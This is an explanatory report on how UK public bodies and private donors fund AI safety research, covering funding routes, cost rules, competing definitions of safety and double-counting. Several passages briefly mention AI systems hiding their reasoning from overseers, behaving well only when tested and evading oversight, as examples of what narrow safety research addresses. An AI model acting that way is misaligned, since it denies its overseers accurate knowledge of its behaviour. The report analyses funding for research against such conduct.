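# Public and philanthropic funding for AI safety research in the United Kingdom

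## Who funds British AI safety research and how the money is counted

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. In the United Kingdom, the government and private donors fund this research. Three public bodies distribute the government's share. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the main public funder of research in every field. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is much smaller and funds ambitious projects that may well fail. The AI Security Institute (AISI), known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced AI models with its own staff and also pays outside researchers. The private donors are wealthy individuals and foundations, some of whom rely on advisers in London to find projects.

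Adding these funding streams together does not give a reliable total, because the funders define safety differently and pay different shares of a project's cost, and some pay into each other's schemes.

### From the Treasury to a research team

All three public bodies get their money through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT agrees its funding each year with the Treasury and Parliament (DSIT, 2026), then divides its research budget among the organisations it oversees. For the four financial years from April 2026 to March 2030, DSIT (2025) planned £38.6 billion for UKRI, £1.22 billion for ARIA and £240 million for AISI. UKRI's allocation is about 160 times AISI's, though most of it has nothing to do with AI. DSIT calls these figures a guide, and actual spending may differ because it can move money between years and programmes.

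UKRI is an umbrella for seven research councils and two other bodies, one of which, Innovate UK, supports businesses. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) is the most important council for AI. Researchers apply to the council, but the grant goes to the university or other organisation that employs them. Someone without a host organisation generally cannot apply.

Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) by its own Act. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds it through annual grant in aid but leaves it largely independent in choosing what to fund. Universities, companies, charities and individuals can all apply to ARIA, which normally wants more than half of a project's costs and staff time to be in the UK. In the year to March 2026, universities received 38% of its research awards by value, non-profit organisations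 29%, companies 21% and individuals 0.3%, according to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* (2026). About 15% of the money went abroad, so not all funding from a British body supports research in Britain.

AISI is part of DSIT, and its grants have reached researchers by more than one route. In its first scheme, EPSRC and Innovate UK ran the peer review, AISI made the final decisions, and UKRI paid the lead organisation (AI Safety Institute, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, 2024). That organisation could pass up to 30% of the grant to partners overseas. Applicants to a later scheme, the Alignment Project, submitted their budgets through DSIT's own portal. A payment from UKRI can therefore be for a grant that AISI chose.

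### From a donor to a grantee

Private money passes through fewer intermediaries. A donor can give directly to a charity or university, or can use a philanthropic adviser, an organisation that finds and recommends grants, and decide whether to fund the grants it recommends. Several donors can also put money into a pooled fund, whose managers choose the recipients. Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge, both in London, advise donors and run pooled funds.

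Any total for private funding is likely to miss some gifts and may count others twice. If an adviser recommends a £1 million grant and a donor pays it, the adviser may report the £1 million as money "moved" or "directed", and the donor may report it as money given. Charities publish annual accounts, but individuals giving from personal wealth have no general duty to say where the money went.

One fund also combines public and private money. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists supporters including UKRI and ARIA, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, philanthropic organisations such as Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

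### Three ways of choosing projects

The research councils mostly use peer review. Experts, some nominated by the applicant and some by EPSRC, assess each proposal independently. A panel then compares their reports and ranks the proposals for funding. According to UKRI's *Role of panel meetings in peer review*, the panel does not review the proposals afresh or study their costs in detail. Peer review makes it hard for one enthusiast to push a favourite through, but it is less well suited to a young field, where few people are qualified to write the reviews, or to building a set of projects that depend on each other.

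ARIA gives much more power to one person, the programme director. Directors are usually scientists, engineers or entrepreneurs, and each designs a programme and selects its projects. Under ARIA's (2024) rules, an applicant first sends a concept paper of no more than three pages. The director and at least one outside reviewer read it, and ARIA then encourages or discourages a full proposal. For full proposals, the director works with at least three expert reviewers, two of them from outside the agency. The reviewers give scores but cannot pass or reject anyone, and the overall scores are not averages. The director proposes the set of projects that best serves the programme and defends it at a meeting, and the chief executive gives final approval. A director with a conflict of interest must hand the proposal to another director.

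Directors keep much of this control after the work starts. ARIA reviews projects every quarter, and a director can change a grant's size or expected results, or end it for lack of progress. A programme can therefore follow a single idea closely and drop it quickly, but its success depends heavily on whether the director's idea is right.

The third method is the grantmaker's own judgement. Staff at a foundation or pooled fund look for promising people, ask others about them and decide whom to fund, with or without an open call. They can back a new organisation that has no academic record. However, outsiders may see little of the reasoning, and applicants unknown to the staff may struggle to be considered.

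AISI has mixed these methods. Outside reviewers assessed proposals for its systemic safety grants, and the rules allowed some random selection in shortlisting, but AISI made the final decision. For the Alignment Project, AISI offered each shortlisted applicant a "Research Sponsor" to help improve the proposal before the final assessment. This is more like a foundation working with a grantee than an anonymous competition.

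### What a £1 million project costs the university

British universities price research at its full economic cost. This covers direct costs, such as salaries, and indirect costs (building space, central services, depreciation and a contribution to investment in infrastructure), according to the University of Reading's *Introduction to full economic costing*. Research councils normally pay 80% of that figure. The university must agree to find the rest from other resources, according to UKRI's *Costs you can apply for*.

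Other public funders have different rules. ARIA pays 100% of eligible costs and accepts full economic costing from universities. It says this is because its projects may not fit the usual pace and incentives of university life, and because some universities can afford to subsidise research much better than others. The Alignment Project also covers 100% of eligible costs, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lets applicants claim no overheads, claim overheads at a flat 20% of labour costs, or submit a full calculation for the institute to check.

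To illustrate how much the rules matter, suppose a university project has a full economic cost of £1 million, with an invented split of £500,000 for staff, £100,000 for equipment and travel, and £400,000 for overheads.

| Funder and rule | Funder pays | University finds |
|---|---|---|
| Research council, 80% of full economic cost | £800,000 | £200,000 |
| ARIA, 100% of eligible costs | £1,000,000 | Nothing |
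| Alignment Project, flat-rate overheads | £700,000 | £300,000 |
| Alignment Project, calculated overheads | Up to £1,000,000 | Whatever AISI disallows |

On these numbers, a grant that covers "100% of eligible costs" can leave the university worse off than one that covers 80% of all costs. The University of Reading tells its staff that charities set their own rules and do not accept full economic costing, so a private grant may also leave some costs uncovered.

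Grants of the same size can support different amounts of research. At the normal rate, £8 million from a research council supports work that costs £10 million, while £8 million from ARIA supports work that costs £8 million. The remaining £2 million for the research council project may come partly from the general research funding that the government gives universities, which is unlikely to be counted in a total for AI safety.

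### What counts as safety research

In the narrow sense, AI safety covers work on the dangers of very capable systems. It includes alignment (making systems reliably act as people intend), control (preventing harm from a system even if it is not aligned), and testing for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

The research councils have more often used the label trustworthy AI, which covers systems that are reliable, fair, explainable and accountable. Much of this work concerns ordinary software in hospitals, banks or public services. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) added another category, systemic safety, with its first grants. It defined this as protecting societies and their key infrastructure from the risks of AI in use, whereas model safety means making the models themselves safer.

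Three hypothetical projects costing £1 million each could count as £1 million, £2 million or £3 million of AI safety funding, depending on the definition. The first checks whether an AI model hides its reasoning from the people overseeing it. The second works out how a bank payment system would cope if thousands of AI agents failed at once. The third makes diagnostic software explain its results to doctors. A narrow definition includes only the first project, one that covers systemic safety adds the second, and one that also covers trustworthy AI adds the third.

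The broad count is defensible because methods for explaining or checking a modest system sometimes carry over to a more powerful one, and the same researchers may work on both. But a fairness audit of a lending model reveals very little about a system that behaves well only while someone is testing it. A large total for trustworthy AI is therefore weak evidence that anyone is working on the problem of such systems.

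How general AI spending is classified can greatly change the total for safety research, because the general AI budget is so much bigger than the safety schemes. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* puts planned investment in AI at £1.584 billion over the four years to March 2030. UKRI divides that sum between government priorities and support for companies, which doesn't show how much is for safety. Counting a tenth of the sum as trustworthy AI would add £158 million to a British safety total, or about two-thirds of AISI's planned budget for the same years.

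ARIA's programmes raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Its Safeguarded AI programme develops tools for formal verification, which uses machine-checked mathematical proofs to show that a system meets a stated specification. This work is clearly relevant to safety, but it is neither alignment nor control in the usual sense. A newer ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, aims to let AI agents negotiate and coordinate securely, and people may disagree about whether to include it in the total.

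### Announced, committed, awarded and spent

Funders also report their money at different stages. ARIA's figures for the agency as a whole show how far apart the stages can be.

| Stage | Meaning | ARIA, all fields |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The total a funder makes public, often as a maximum | £800 million, its early headline figure |
| Committed | Money the funder has bound itself to pay | £514.1 million in active agreements at 31 March 2026 |
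| Awarded | Money granted to chosen projects | £221 million in new agreements in 2025–26 |
| Spent | The cost of work and running expenses in the period | £152.3 million in 2025–26, including £128.5 million on research and development |

These figures overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice. For instance, most of the £221 million in new agreements is included in the £514.1 million. Spending can also lag an award by years, because ARIA normally pays quarterly in arrears, once a team can show what it has spent. In 2024–25 the agency signed agreements worth £295 million but spent only £16.5 million on research and development.

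Some announced money may never reach a researcher. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's backing as £59 million. In the two years to March 2026, ARIA spent £16.9 million on Mathematics for Safe AI, the wider research area that includes the programme. The programme is still running, so the rest may still be spent. But the £59 million is the amount ARIA has said it will provide, and reporting it as spending overstates the amount spent by a factor of at least three.

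The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, and DSIT's plan allows £60 million a year from April 2026 "to maintain current operations". AISI has more than 100 technical staff, who test models and do research. The money spent on their work counts as government spending on AI safety, but universities and charities cannot apply for it. DSIT's published figure does not separate staff and computing from grants, so the £66 million cannot be included in a total of grants.

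Money in joint funds can be counted twice. The AI Security Institute reports that the Alignment Project's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. To take a hypothetical figure, if UKRI had contributed £5 million, that money could be counted under either UKRI or the Alignment Project, but counting it under both would make the total £5 million too high. The £27 million also cannot all be counted as British public money, because companies, philanthropists and foreign governments support the fund too.

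## Research council money for trustworthy and responsible AI, 2018 to 2026

UKRI began work in April 2018. Since 2020 it has announced about £78 million for programmes mainly about trustworthy or responsible AI, in areas such as driverless vehicles, policing and education. None of these programmes has alignment or control as its main subject. Whether the money counts as AI safety funding therefore depends on how useful the research is for understanding more advanced systems.

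### From driverless cars to responsible AI

In June 2020 UKRI announced £33 million for the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes autonomous systems as ones that gather information about their surroundings, learn, adapt and make decisions with little or no human control. Its examples are mostly machines that move, such as driverless cars, drones and robots.

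EPSRC managed the programme and set aside £12 million for a central hub, according to the University of Nottingham's *Nottingham experts join drive to develop trustworthy autonomous systems*. Southampton led the hub, with Nottingham and King's College London as partners. Its job was to coordinate seven research projects, called nodes, each studying one aspect of trustworthiness. Bristol led the node on functionality, according to UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched*. Heriot-Watt led on trust, Leicester on verifiability and Lancaster on security, according to ARPAS-UK, a trade body for the drone industry. The trust node cost £3 million. If the other six cost about the same, the nodes and the hub account for the whole £33 million.

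Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub* explains that the hub's researchers wanted autonomous systems to pass formal assurance and certification and also to satisfy users, industry and the public. A delivery drone, for example, could meet every engineering standard and still fail if the people living under its route didn't want it there.

The aim soon widened from autonomous machines to AI in general. UKRI's *Transforming our world with AI* (2021) included "responsible and trustworthy AI technologies" among the things the funder hoped to support. In June 2023 UKRI awarded £31 million to Responsible AI UK, a consortium led by Gopal Ramchurn at Southampton.

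Responsible AI UK does its own research and funds research by others. UKRI had suggested splitting the initial money into three roughly equal parts, for the leadership team and its research, for projects chosen by the consortium, and for small competitions open to outsiders. The consortium, which UKRI selected, has therefore chosen many of the projects.

In May 2024 the RAI UK consortium's three largest projects, which it calls keystone projects, received £10.5 million. That money came out of the original £31 million award, according to UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*, so adding the two figures would count it twice. RAI UK has since put its UKRI funding at £35 million and says that over £17 million has gone into projects.

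The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) runs a smaller programme called Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID). In February 2024 it announced £2 million for ten six-month studies of what responsible AI means in education, policing and the creative industries. It also confirmed £7.6 million for a second phase, with larger demonstration projects, fellowships and professional training.

### Hubs and laboratories for AI in general

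On the same day, EPSRC announced a much larger sum of £80 million for nine AI research hubs, an average of almost £9 million each. Three work on the mathematics and computing behind AI, and six on its use in science, engineering and real-world data, according to UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations*. Their subjects include drug and materials chemistry, microchip design and personalised healthcare.

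A few of the hubs do safety-relevant work. Lancaster's ProbAI hub studies how to build measures of uncertainty into AI. Newcastle leads a hub on how cyberattacks and other disturbances affect "edge" AI, which runs close to where data is collected instead of in a distant data centre. One of Bristol's two hubs aims to make systems of many connected parts resilient and trustworthy. But the hubs belong to a general AI programme, so counting all £80 million as safety money would overstate safety funding.

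EPSRC also announced £9 million for partnerships between British and American researchers. Part of this was for "safer, responsible, and trustworthy AI" and part was for using AI in science, but no breakdown was published.

The largest recent award has even less to do with safety. In June 2026 UKRI announced up to £60 million for two AI laboratories, one led by University College London and the other by Oxford. The first will develop open-source AI that can run on widely available hardware, and the second will look for ways for AI to learn without huge central computing facilities. The UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* says the money will cover six years and the labs will also get computing power worth tens of millions of pounds. The government also hopes the labs will make AI more reliable, but their main purpose is to make it more capable and cheaper to use.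 The £60 million maximum is nearly twice the budget of the whole Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme.

| Programme | Sum announced | Mainly about trust or responsibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, 2020 | £33 million | Yes |
| Responsible AI UK, 2023 | £35 million on its latest figure | Yes |
| BRAID studies and second phase, 2024 | £9.6 million | Yes |
| UK–US partnerships, 2024 | £9 million | Partly |
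| Nine EPSRC hubs, 2024 | £80 million | No |
| Two AI laboratories, 2026 | Up to £60 million | No |

The three programmes marked "yes" come to £77.6 million. Including everything in the table would raise the total to £226.6 million. The £77.6 million is spread over nearly eight years, from mid-2020 to early 2028, or about £10 million a year. AISI's planned budget is about six times that annual figure, though only part of it goes on grants.

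### Doctoral students and fellows

UKRI announced 12 new AI centres for doctoral training in autumn 2023. These centres train PhD students in groups while they do their own research. UKRI said the centres would give the country the skills to "seize the potential of the AI era", an aim much broader than safety. They may matter more to safety than that aim suggests, because alignment and control are small fields that need people with strong technical training, and students who learn machine learning on a council grant can later move into either one.

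UKRI's latest plans for doctoral training are mainly about using AI. In its delivery plan for 2026–27, UKRI promises that at least 90% of its doctoral students will have access to relevant AI training, whatever their discipline. A biologist who learns to analyse images with AI would count towards that target.

UKRI also funds individual researchers through fellowships. In June 2023 it awarded £8 million to two Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellows. In autumn 2026 it named another 20 Turing AI Fellows, whose topics range from personalised medicine to clean energy and nuclear safety. These are applications of AI, and good research on them would not necessarily make AI itself safer.

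Some BRAID fellows work inside DSIT, the communications regulator Ofcom and other public bodies, on subjects including AI regulation and safety, intellectual property and public trust in AI-generated information. The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, pays part of the cost of the fellowships.

### The 2026 strategy reserves nothing for safety

UKRI published its first AI strategy in February 2026. "Championing responsible and trustworthy AI" is one of its six priority areas, alongside technology development, AI for research, skills, business adoption and infrastructure. UKRI gives no funding figure for any of the six. Its budget has no line for safety or trust either, so none of the planned £1.584 billion for AI is formally reserved for them.

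According to UKRI, the AI budget for government priorities will rise from £143 million in 2026–27 to £397 million in 2029–30, and support for AI companies will rise from £101 million to £127 million. AI's share of the whole government priorities budget will rise from about 7% to 18%. The Campaign for Science and Engineering, which lobbies for research funding, calculates a rise from 15% to 32%, but those percentages match AI's share of only the part of that budget set aside for industrial sectors.

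Nothing in UKRI's plans suggests that it will split the money equally between the six areas, which would give trustworthy AI £264 million. For 2026–27, UKRI lists responsible AI training for small and medium-sized companies, through BRAID, and studies and international partnerships to help set global standards under this heading. When it launched the strategy, UKRI highlighted up to £137 million for AI in science, up to £250 million for cloud computing and £36 million for a supercomputer in Cambridge, all of which the government had already announced.

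The strategy treats trust as a subject for research as well as training. UKRI says it will support technical work on assurance, safety, explainability and reducing bias, and by 2031 it wants tested systems operating in regulated sectors "with demonstrable safety, fairness and accountability". In the foreword, Charlotte Deane, who heads EPSRC and UKRI's AI programme, names alignment and malicious use among the issues UKRI must take into account, but the plans for the six areas don't mention alignment.

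### How a council call becomes a grant

A researcher with an idea can apply to EPSRC at any time through its open schemes, but the large AI awards came from calls, in which UKRI says what it wants and invites bids. The call for what became Responsible AI UK offered one award of up to £25 million, with the possibility of another £5 million. UKRI's *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence* sets out the procedure:

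1. Teams told UKRI that they intended to bid and described their project in 200 words.
2. Each lead organisation submitted a full application by 23 February 2023. It included a case of up to eight pages, a budget, CVs and letters from partners.
3. The councils checked that each bid fitted the call.
4. A panel of experts from several disciplines compared the bids and drew up a shortlist.
5. Two weeks later, a panel interviewed the lead researcher and up to four colleagues from each remaining team, and then ranked the bids.

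Skipping the written reviews by outside experts that its councils normally use helped UKRI move fast. The grant had to start by 1 May 2023, 67 days after the deadline, and UKRI announced the winner in June. The money took longer to reach individual projects because the consortium had to run its own selection. It announced the keystone projects in May 2024, about 15 months after UKRI's deadline.

The call for the new AI laboratories opened in March 2026 with up to £40 million for a single lab, and the government announced two labs in June. Raia Hadsell, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind and one of DSIT's AI ambassadors, chaired the peer review panel, according to Computer Weekly's *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research*.

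Only universities, research council institutes, NHS bodies with research capacity and some other approved research organisations could lead a bid for the 2023 award. The lead researcher had to live in the UK and usually needed a post at lecturer level or above. Companies, and charities that UKRI had not approved as research organisations, could join only as partners. These rules kept many people who study advanced AI from leading bids, because they often work for AI companies or small non-profit groups.

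UKRI also wanted the winner to connect the AI research it already funded, and warned that bids without links to several existing programmes were unlikely to be competitive. This makes sense for a coordinating body, but it favours established groups over newcomers. The university that won had led the previous programme's hub.

Winning a call doesn't guarantee the full sum. Responsible AI UK's original budget was £4 million in the first year, £6 million in the second and £5 million in each of the last three, with a review in year two to settle the later plans. The terms for the 2026 laboratory were stricter, according to *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, a notice from C2D3, the University of Cambridge's data science centre. EPSRC would pay up to £6 million for the first 18 months of research and up to £1.9 million for doctoral training. Up to £32 million more depended on passing a review, so less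 than £8 million of the £40 million ministers announced for the laboratory was free of that condition.

### Four funded projects

Four projects from different programmes show more clearly what the money funds than the programme titles do. UKRI published its announcements when the work began, so they describe aims rather than results.

**Trust in autonomous systems (£3 million).** Helen Hastie at Heriot-Watt University led the node on trust, with colleagues at Imperial College London and Manchester. The team combined robotics, cognitive science and psychology to study trust between people and machines, National Technology News reported in *Universities get £3m to bring trust to autonomous systems*. The work is related to safety, though it isn't safety research in the narrow sense. Its closest link is the problem of people trusting a machine too much, because a supervisor who approves everything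 won't catch the machine's mistakes.

PROBabLE Futures (nearly £3.5 million) is one of Responsible AI UK's keystone projects and concerns the use of AI by police and courts. Mistakes could deprive people of their liberty, so the project deals with a serious harm from AI. It would still fall outside the narrow definition, because the danger comes from how institutions use fairly ordinary tools.

**Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins (about £200,000, if the ten BRAID studies shared their £2 million equally).** A digital twin is a computer model of a real object or system, such as a bridge or a power grid. Christopher Burr at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, set out to turn an existing assurance platform into an open-source tool that developers would use to work through ethical problems and show why others should trust their system. This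 project is also outside the narrow definition, but its method could carry over to advanced AI models, because a company releasing one also has to explain, with evidence, why it believes the model is safe.

**ProbAI**, led by Paul Fearnhead at Lancaster, uses probability theory to make AI systems represent their own uncertainty. Its share of the funding is about £8.9 million if the nine hubs split their £80 million equally. Of the four, it has the best claim to be safety research, because a system that can tell when it is likely to be wrong can stop and ask a person. But the hub studies AI in general, and a well-calibrated model could still pursue a goal its users never intended.

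None of the four clearly meets the narrow definition. They are a small and unrepresentative sample, but each was a plausible candidate.

UKRI built checks into Responsible AI UK, but none of them is an independent evaluation. The consortium must send UKRI annual progress reports and regular financial returns, and UKRI planned its own review in the second year. An advisory board of outsiders must meet at least every six months, but UKRI appoints a representative to it. These checks can show whether the consortium is spending its money properly and doing what it promised, but they were not designed to measure whether any AI system became safer as a result.

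### Is this AI safety research?

People who worry mainly about very capable systems object to counting this work as AI safety research because most of it concerns tools that may be unreliable, unfair or hard to understand. A police tool that exaggerates the risk posed by some suspects does real harm, but it doesn't try to evade oversight by the officer using it, whereas a system capable enough to recognise a test might.

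The wording of the 2023 call supports the objection. UKRI listed fairness, privacy, transparency, reliability, robustness, safety and security among the gaps in existing technology, but didn't mention deception by AI systems, loss of human control or dangerous capabilities. Its desired outcomes included wider acceptance of AI and faster adoption by businesses and consumers. These are reasonable goals for a public funder, but a team that found a popular kind of system too dangerous to use would have set back both, even though its safety research was valuable.

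A common argument is that verification, robustness and human oversight are safety research under another name, and for verification it is quite convincing. Testing samples a system's behaviour, whereas a mathematical proof covers every case within its assumptions, so a system can't pass by behaving well only when someone is watching. The Leicester node on verifiability and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme draw on the same branch of computer science. But a proof needs a precise statement of what the system should do. Engineers can write one for a drone that must stay 50 metres from an airport fence, but nobody knows how to write one for "do what people intend". Today's largest models are also far too big to verify in full.

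Robustness research is also partly relevant to AI safety. A model that fails on unusual inputs is dangerous whether it drives a car or runs a company's computer network, and some of the methods for finding such failures are the same. But a robust system is one that does its job under difficult conditions, so if it has the wrong goal, robustness may only make it pursue that goal more reliably.

The two kinds of research differ most clearly on human oversight. Studies of how drivers stop paying attention in automated cars are useful to anyone designing a job in which a person approves an AI agent's actions all day. In both cases, the person could spot a mistake if they were alert. Scalable oversight addresses the harder problem of AI work that is too advanced or too extensive for a person to judge even with full attention. Better displays and training won't solve this problem, and the council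 programmes hardly address it.

The reply therefore justifies treating some council research as a source of methods and trained people for AI safety, but not adding the whole £78 million to a total for work on advanced AI. UKRI has also contributed to the Alignment Project and helped to run AISI's systemic safety grants, which it would have had less reason to do if its existing programmes already covered this work.

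## Private donors and their London advisers, 2015 to 2026

Private donors were paying for research on very capable AI before UKRI existed. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, used a $10 million gift from Elon Musk to run a grant competition, and awarded $1.5 million to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. Later that year the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, awarded £10 million for what became Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, had already co-founded and helped fund the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. His later British grants include about $250,000 each for Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deception, and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

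### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched a much larger donor, the FTX Future Fund. They planned to give away at least $100 million within a year. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

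Grantees still waiting for payment lost the money, even if they had already hired people. Those that had been paid worried about having to return the money, because American law lets a bankruptcy estate reclaim some payments made before a company fails.

The clearest British case is Effective Ventures, a charity in Oxford with an American sister charity. At the end of 2023 the two agreed to pay the FTX estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Not all of that money was for AI, but Effective Ventures was also the legal home of several smaller organisations, including Longview Philanthropy (Townsend, 2023, *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*), which AI safety donors relied on for advice.

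### Two advisers with different kinds of donor

Musk and Tallinn already knew researchers in the field, but someone who has just sold a company may know none and have no staff to judge which projects are good. Longview and Founders Pledge offer to assess projects for such donors.

Natalie Cargill founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018, after working as a barrister in London and with the United Nations Human Rights Council, according to its staff profile *Natalie Cargill*. Simran Dhaliwal, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, is now its chief executive. Longview advises donors mainly on AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, and does not charge them.

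Longview Philanthropy's main clients are people who give more than $1 million a year. In April 2025 it also began offering its AI recommendations to anyone giving over $100,000 a year to AI safety, according to its *Longview is now offering AI grant recommendations to donors*. Most of these donors are anonymous. The advisory board includes Louis Salkind, president of the Bright Horizon Foundation, and Luke Ding, an investor and philanthropist, according to Longview's *About*, though board members do not necessarily give through Longview.

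Longview has British origins, but part of the organisation is American. Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* lists offices in Washington, San Francisco and London, and its *Organizational Structure* describes two legally separate bodies, a British not-for-profit company and an American charity. The AI team's listed specialities include American AI policy, the security of AI systems and AI governance in "middle powers", which may include Britain, but nobody is listed as covering the UK specifically.

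Founders Pledge is a British charity with a London address. It registered in June 2015 and has also used the name Founders Forum for Good, according to Open Charities' *Founders Pledge Ltd*. David Goldberg co-founded it. Its members are entrepreneurs who promise to give away part of what they make when they sell their companies, so the charity often waits years for the money and can't easily predict the amount.

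Founders Pledge is by far the broader of the two. Its members give to many causes, including global health and climate change, so its total income is a poor guide to its work on AI. The Charity Commission's *Financial history Founders Pledge Ltd* shows income rising from £19.8 million in 2020 to £245.8 million in 2024, and spending rising from £9.8 million to £156.2 million. In 2024 the charity took in almost £90 million more than it spent, so even across all causes, a year's donations are a poor measure of what reached projects that year.

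### Who pays for the advice

Longview does not charge donors for its advice, and much of the money to pay its staff has come from Open Philanthropy, the American grantmaker long regarded as the largest private funder of AI safety. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to Longview worth about $22.3 million, of which nearly $20 million is general support. The largest grant, in October 2024, was for Longview's operational costs (Open Philanthropy, *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)*, 2024). It was announced as $15.2 million and is now listed at almost $16 million. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support* covers four earlier grants for the same purpose, totalling about $4 million.

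The other grants were for particular projects, including $770,000 for AI policy development at the OECD and $500,000 for "Nuclear Security Grantmaking". That title suggests that Longview would pass on at least some of the money, which could then be counted twice.

Open Philanthropy's share of Longview's costs is hard to work out because Longview's British company files micro-company accounts, the shortest kind the law allows, according to Companies House's *Filing history for LONGVIEW INC. LTD (14444004)*. The public version of these accounts need not include income or spending.

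Founders Pledge also receives money from Open Philanthropy, which supported it in November 2023. In 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $4 million over two years for general support, according to Longterm Wiki's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2025)*, which reproduces entries from the grantmaker's database. The rest of the charity's funding comes from its members and other donors. Founders Pledge covers the cost of managing its catastrophic risks fund, so every dollar given to the fund can go to projects.

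### How much has gone to AI safety

Neither adviser publishes a complete yearly total for AI. Their reports cover particular funds, and each figure measures something different.

| Period | Adviser and fund | Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Longview, Emerging Challenges Fund | $732,000, including $430,000 for AI | Awarded |
| 2024 | Longview, Emerging Challenges Fund | $1.29 million, including about $1 million for work at least partly on AI | Awarded |
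| December 2024 to September 2025 | Longview, Frontier AI Fund | $20 million | Raised |
| December 2024 to September 2025 | Longview, Frontier AI Fund | $11.1 million | Spent |
| 2025 | Longview, all funds and advice | Over $50 million, all causes | "Directed" |
| 2025 | Founders Pledge, Global Catastrophic Risks Fund | $8.25 million, all causes | Received |
| 2025 | Founders Pledge, Global Catastrophic Risks Fund | $1.68 million, including about $990,000 for work at least partly on AI | Awarded |
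| January to June 2026 | Founders Pledge, Global Catastrophic Risks Fund | Over $1 million for AI | "Directed" |

The $50 million is the figure most likely to mislead. It combines money from Longview Philanthropy's own funds with money that donors gave on its advice, and it covers more than 50 projects across all of Longview's causes. It also includes the Frontier AI Fund's 2025 payments, so adding the two figures would count those payments twice. The term "directed" doesn't indicate whether the donor would have given to the same project anyway.

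The Frontier AI Fund is the best evidence that Longview has become a substantial AI funder. It started at the end of 2024, and Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports payments to 18 organisations in its first nine months, averaging about $617,000 each. The payments totalled a little over £8 million, not far below the roughly £10 million a year that UKRI's trustworthy AI programmes have cost on average. But unlike those British programmes, the fund can pay organisations anywhere.

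Longview chooses the Frontier AI Fund's grants itself, and it recommends grants to donors who prefer to pay directly. It also runs private funds for nuclear weapons policy and for "digital sentience", the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally.

Founders Pledge also both makes grants and advises donors. It lists "advised grants", which outside philanthropists paid themselves, separately from those of its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. Three advised grants made between September 2023 and January 2024 total $5.7 million, while the fund had granted only $3.6 million in total by the end of 2025. Counting only the fund's grants would therefore miss most of the money its managers have influenced, but treating the advised grants as Founders Pledge's own money would overstate how much the charity controls.

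The fund still held most of the money it had received at the end of 2025. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* (2025) puts the balance on 3 December at $7.5 million, more than four times what the fund granted that year. According to the report, much of the money arrived late in 2025 and the fund would spend most of it in the following quarters. The fund put over $1 million into projects on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, in the first half of 2026, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). That is more than its AI grants for the whole of 2025.

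Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* gives a still larger figure, $10.8 million, for contributions to the charity's whole catastrophic risks programme in 2025. That total includes gifts to this fund, gifts to the Patient Philanthropy Fund and members' direct contributions to projects. So it overlaps with the $8.25 million, and much of it had not reached a grantee by the end of the year.

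### The end of Longview's public fund

Small donors could use Longview's judgement only through a public fund, which it launched with Giving What We Can in August 2022. Giving What We Can began in Oxford and encourages people to give at least a tenth of their income to charity. The fund was first called the Longtermism Fund and later the Emerging Challenges Fund. It received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025.

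Longview closed the fund to new donations in 2026. Since its launch, the fund had granted more than $3.5 million for work on advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*. Longview planned one last round of grants, using donations that arrived by 30 September. It said it was closing the fund because a public fund covering several causes takes a lot of time to run well, and because Longview is better at advising major donors.

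This makes sense for Longview, since the public fund's total over four years was less than a third of what the Frontier AI Fund paid out in nine months. It is a loss for everyone else, because the public fund published its grants and the private funds report only to their donors.

### How Longview makes a grant

Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes the usual procedure. Staff and outside experts draw up a longlist of projects, and the most promising get a two-stage investigation of the people involved, the likely effects, the possible harms and what would happen without the money. At least two staff members must consider the project exceptional. Donors then receive a written report that includes predictions and the best case against the grant.

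Townsend was able to check how this works in practice. He was evaluating Longview for Giving What We Can, and saw its private papers on several grants. He published an account of one from the Emerging Challenges Fund without naming the recipient:

1. **Finding the project.** Another funder referred it to Longview. Townsend thought there were good reasons for the Emerging Challenges Fund to pay, but they were confidential.
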